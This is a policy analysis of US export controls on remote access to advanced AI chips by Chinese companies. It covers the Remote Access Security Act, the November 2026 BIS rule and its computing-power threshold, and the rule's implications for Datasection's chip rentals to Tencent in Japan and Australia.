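Critics in Congress argued that letting Chinese companies rent chips abroad defeated the purpose of the export controls, which are meant to limit the computing power available to those companies. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, said that American chips in data centres outside China were fuelling the Chinese Communist Party's AI ambitions, according to Latham & Watkins. Senator Dave McCormick complained that "bad actors" could train models on advanced chips and that BIS had no authority to require a licence.

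The purpose may be narrower than this. BIS limited its May 2025 guidance to weapons and military intelligence. Its November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose what people see on shopping and social media sites, because they "do not pose the same national security threat". Tencent runs large social media services, so some of its computing could be harmless on this view.

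BIS requires a licence for any sale of these chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the company only wants them for games or advertising. In the November 2026 rule, it also says it wants to undermine such companies' ability to train advanced models, since these could support military and intelligence work. A company can train a model for commercial reasons, and its government can later use it for other purposes. The H200 licences suggest that Washington wants to keep Chinese companies behind the leading American ones rather than deny them all computing power. Renting out B300s undermines that aim too, since it gives Tencent access to better chips than Washington lets it import.

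Another defence of renting is that a renter has less control over the chips than an owner. The chips stay under the law of an allied country, whose officials can inspect them, and the provider can cut the customer off. Datasection, for example, can reportedly cancel if US–China rules tighten. Losing access would hurt Chinese AI companies. One of them, Moonshot, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from about six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, The Business Times reports.

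Moonshot's estimate also supports the critics' case, because it shows how much rented computing contributes to Chinese models. Cutting off a tenant stops the next training run, but the tenant keeps the models it has already trained. At Moonshot's usual pace, a tenant could put out six major releases during a three-year contract like Datasection's. If McCormick was right about BIS's powers, Washington could not have ordered Datasection to stop. It would have had to persuade the company or an allied government, or threaten to cut off future chips.

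Nvidia defends this business on commercial grounds, arguing that it serves American interests. If Chinese companies cannot rent Nvidia chips, they have more reason to buy from Huawei and write their software for Huawei's chips. The US government shares part of this goal. When BIS (2026) announced the November 2026 rule, it said that the United States was committed to promoting "the global adoption of American technology" for legitimate commercial purposes.

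This is a reason to accept some loss of control, but it doesn't show that the controls still work. Beijing was already steering companies towards Huawei by restricting H200 imports, so access to Nvidia chips abroad would not necessarily keep them using Nvidia. TechRepublic reports that training the most advanced models still requires Nvidia's software and fast connections between chips. In the short run, a Chinese company that lost its rented Blackwells would therefore probably train less rather than move all its work to Huawei. Over several years the risk to Nvidia is greater, because Huawei could use the extra sales to improve its chips and software.

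## How Washington moved to control remote access

Senator McCormick complained that BIS had no authority over rented chips. In 2026, Congress tried to give it that authority and BIS tried to use the powers it already had, with BIS finishing first.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The House first passed a Remote Access Security Act in 2024 as part of a package of legislation on China, but it stalled in the Senate, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a new bill, H.R. 2683, in 2025. He told Congress that remote access gave China "a real tool to sidestep" controls on physical exports, as ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026.

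The Act would let BIS regulate foreign persons' access, through the internet or a cloud service, to any item subject to the EAR, according to Latham & Watkins. BIS can now generally require a licence for a chip only when it is exported, reexported or transferred within a country. Under the Act, it could control a rental even if the chip had not moved and its use had not changed. The Act would not ban any rental by itself, because BIS would still have to decide which chips and customers needed a licence. Cloud companies would also have to check more closely who their customers are, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*.

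The Senate version, S. 3519, has sponsors from both parties. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* lists the Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and the Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons. Some supporters want a broader text. According to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief by the think tank IAPS, the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure services too narrowly. Industry groups and foreign governments worry instead that Washington would gain sweeping power over a cross-border service.

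As of mid-November 2026, only the House had passed the bill. It will lapse if the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. A separate Cloud Security Act dates from June 2026.

### What the November 2026 rule covers

BIS released its own rule on 16 November 2026, days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive following scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. The main provision, 15 C.F.R. § 744.24, requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips with "knowledge" that they are for a data centre that will provide significant computing power to or for certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. BIS reviews applications case by case, so the rule is not an outright ban.

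The rule covers advanced AI chips, the computers that contain them, and related software and technology. Blackwell chips are well within these categories. Many export controls exempt foreign-made products with a small share of American content, but Morrison Foerster notes that this one does not. Datasection's suppliers therefore could not avoid the rule by building the servers in Taiwan.

The "knowledge" test covers what the company knew at the time of the transaction, including any high probability it was aware of. BIS also expects chip exporters and data centres to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership by persons in the restricted countries. A supplier to Datasection would have to investigate both Datasection's shareholders and its tenant. First Plus's reported Chinese owner would be a reason to ask questions.

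BIS calls the new control "a logical extension" of the existing licence requirement for chips sent to companies with a Chinese parent. That requirement already covered chip sales to a Tencent subsidiary in Tokyo because of where its parent is headquartered. The same test now also applies when a provider rents the subsidiary a large number of chips.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the EAR's measure of computing power. The limit applies to the computing power a data centre provides to these companies, not to the data centre's size. Operators have to add up the computing power across "linked" data centres, meaning sites they network to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Datasection sells its TAIZA software for managing GPUs in several countries together, so its sites might count as linked.

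BIS also covered data centres that already have their chips. If such a data centre starts providing significant computing power to a Chinese-headquartered company, BIS counts this as a "transfer". The owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer needs a licence, even if they had no part in the original sale.

According to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026), there is an exception for access that a customer uses exclusively for commercial recommender systems, subject to reporting requirements. Tencent could perhaps use the exception for chips that rank posts or advertisements, but not for a cluster that also trains a general-purpose language model.

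### When it applies

The rule took effect on 19 November, when the Federal Register published it, although ABC News, carrying an Associated Press story, had reported on 16 November that it took effect immediately. Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to the companies concerned have 90 days from publication, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Anyone can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027. BIS can revise it afterwards, but companies have to comply in the meantime.

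Existing providers that want to continue but miss the deadline "face future export restrictions". The wording suggests that BIS is relying partly on its control over future chip shipments, since an operator that already has its hardware could otherwise carry on.

### Why the Act would go further

The rule doesn't make remote access an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS has narrowed its earlier position on cloud computing but hasn't abandoned it. A Chinese company can still rent chips abroad below the threshold, and its provider needs no licence under this provision.

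The control applies to the movement or transfer of chips, so it also seems not to cover data centres in the United States. If an American cloud company buys chips for a site in Virginia and rents them to Tencent, the chips stay in the country, so there may be no export, reexport or transfer for BIS to license. The Act would cover this case by letting BIS regulate the access itself. It would also give BIS a stronger legal basis for controlling overseas rentals, because BIS would no longer have to argue that a new customer amounts to a transfer.

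### How many chips reach the threshold

TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. By Nvidia's specifications, a B200 can do about 4,500 trillion operations per second on eight-bit numbers, which gives 4,500 × 8 = 36,000 TPP. A provider would therefore cross the 12,000,000 TPP threshold with its 334th B200, which would take 42 of the eight-chip servers that Datasection buys.

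The B300 is about as fast on eight-bit numbers but faster on four-bit ones, at roughly 13,500 trillion operations per second. The EAR use the bit length that gives the highest result, so a B300 counts as about 54,000 TPP and the 223rd chip crosses the threshold. These are estimates from published speeds, not official classifications, but Datasection's orders exceed the limit by so much that a moderate error would make no difference:

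| Order | Estimated TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Osaka, 5,000 B200 (original plan) | 180 million | 15 |
| Inzai, 5,080 B300 | 274 million | 23 |
| Sydney, 10,000 B300 | 540 million | 45 |

The 2,000 or so B200s that ByteDance rented in Norway come to about six times the threshold.

TPP measures speed, not the total amount of work. A customer that rents 300 B200s for a year can do as much arithmetic as one that rents 10,000 for eleven days, but only the second rental crosses the threshold. A Chinese company could also rent 300 chips from each of ten unconnected providers. This would work poorly for training one large model, which needs a single cluster, but could work well for running finished models. The threshold is therefore better suited to BIS's stated aim of hindering the training of advanced models than to limiting Chinese computing power in general.

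### What the rule means for Datasection

The following analysis is not a finding that Datasection has broken the rule. It assumes that Tencent is the customer for Inzai and Sydney, as the press reported. If the customer were Amazon or Microsoft, § 744.24 would not require a licence for either site.

Neither cluster was in full operation in mid-August 2026, and Datasection's disclosures up to then do not settle what state they were in on 19 November. The obligations depend on that:

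| State of the chips on 19 November 2026 | Who would need a licence | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet shipped | The supplier, Compal or Inventec, if it has "knowledge" of the use | Before shipping |
| Delivered, but not yet providing Tencent with significant computing power | Datasection, or whoever makes the transfer | Before the service crosses the threshold |
| Already providing Tencent with significant computing power | Datasection, to continue the service | 17 February 2027 |

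Datasection may have lost its grace period because of the delays. If it had opened both clusters before the rule was published, it could have kept serving Tencent for another 90 days while it applied for a licence. A cluster that opens later appears to need a licence from the start.

NowNaw's role as an intermediary gives little protection, because the BIS rule covers "direct or indirect" access. 박 (2026) likewise reports in *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* that the rule covers computing power that Chinese companies receive through third parties. It also wouldn't matter if Tencent signed through a subsidiary in Japan or Singapore. Datasection presumably knows who the customer is, since it withholds the name at the customer's request. Compal and Inventec might not have been told, but after the reports in Barron's and the Financial Times, they would struggle to argue that they were unaware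 of a high probability of Chinese use.

BIS could grant a licence. It has already let Tencent import H200s, but approving 10,000 B300s in Sydney would give Tencent access to more powerful chips. A refusal seems more likely, unless Tencent limited the cluster to recommender systems or BIS attached strict conditions.

Without a licence, Datasection would have to cut Tencent's use below the threshold or find another tenant. It can reportedly cancel if US–China rules tighten, but the two contracts are worth $432 million a year at the disclosed prices. If Tencent still uses the interim service's GPUs without Datasection's involvement, the company that owns or operates them would probably have to comply, wherever the hardware is.

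A different part of the rule covers the Thai project. BIS now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Thailand, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Brazil, whoever the customer is, because it considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these as monthly reports.

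Datasection's customer in Thailand is a large US technology company, but Datasection is buying the servers through a London subsidiary. According to Morrison Foerster, the exemption applies if either the "ultimate consignee" (the final recipient of the goods) or the end user is American. Datasection is presumably the recipient, so the exemption may depend on whether the American tenant counts as the end user. Datasection would benefit from arguing that it does, but in Japan and Australia the case for renting to Tencent without a licence relied on treating the operator as the end user and the tenant as only buying a service.

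Servers that reached Thailand before 19 November did not need this new import licence. Some that were still in transit may qualify for a separate 30-day grace period.

### Objections and enforcement

Morrison Foerster's objection to what BIS wrote about earlier data centres matters for Datasection's past rentals as well as its future ones. If renting to a Chinese company was already a transfer before November 2026, Datasection's suppliers or partners might have needed licences they never sought. But BIS also describes the control as new and gives existing providers time to apply, which is hard to reconcile with the view that every earlier rental was a violation. The firm advises companies to consider raising their concerns with BIS, and expects the threshold and the way it adds up linked sites to be major subjects of industry comments.

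Others questioned how the government produced the rule. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed it. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS has to interpret and enforce a rule it didn't write, though that doesn't make the rule invalid. The rule came after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly accused the Commerce Department of acting too slowly on Megaspeed.

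Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, expected the tighter controls to reduce demand for AI computing in Southeast Asia's data centres, 박 reports. He thought Malaysia would suffer most but that Thailand could also be affected. Malaysia is considering its own law to supervise data centres and their use of advanced chips.

Enforcement will be difficult because remote access does not pass through customs. The Carnegie Endowment argued in May that cloud controls would depend partly on how robust their technical enforcement was. The rule covers access through an intermediary, but investigators still have to identify the customer behind the contract. In Datasection's case, still no public document names Tencent. BIS can demand records that reporters cannot, though it may need the host government's help to inspect a site abroad.

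BIS has more leverage over companies that plan to keep growing than over those content with their existing hardware. Datasection, for example, could not build its planned projects if it lost access to Nvidia's chips. The Commerce Department also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system. Using these measures against Japan or Australia would do serious diplomatic harm.

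### Responses from China and the companies

On 17 November, China's Commerce Ministry warned of unspecified countermeasures, EconoTimes reports. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun promised to "do what is necessary" to protect China's rights. Beijing has called the rule "economic coercion", according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026).

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that the rule "sets everyone back in China", regardless of when a company had started leasing or building capacity abroad. He expected it to affect the training schedule for Tencent's next AI models. His remarks support the claim that Tencent relies on overseas chips for training more strongly than the contracts do, although he didn't link any model to Datasection. Alibaba warned that the rule could affect some of its data centre plans abroad and was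 still assessing the consequences.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October that remote access could provide about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s, so Tencent now faces tighter limits on both imports and rentals. Lau expects Chinese companies to rely on domestic chips in the longer run.

Datasection does not appear to have commented publicly on the rule. The news coverage cited here includes no response from the Japanese or Australian government, though each would have to deal with the consequences if a large data centre on its territory lost its main tenant.
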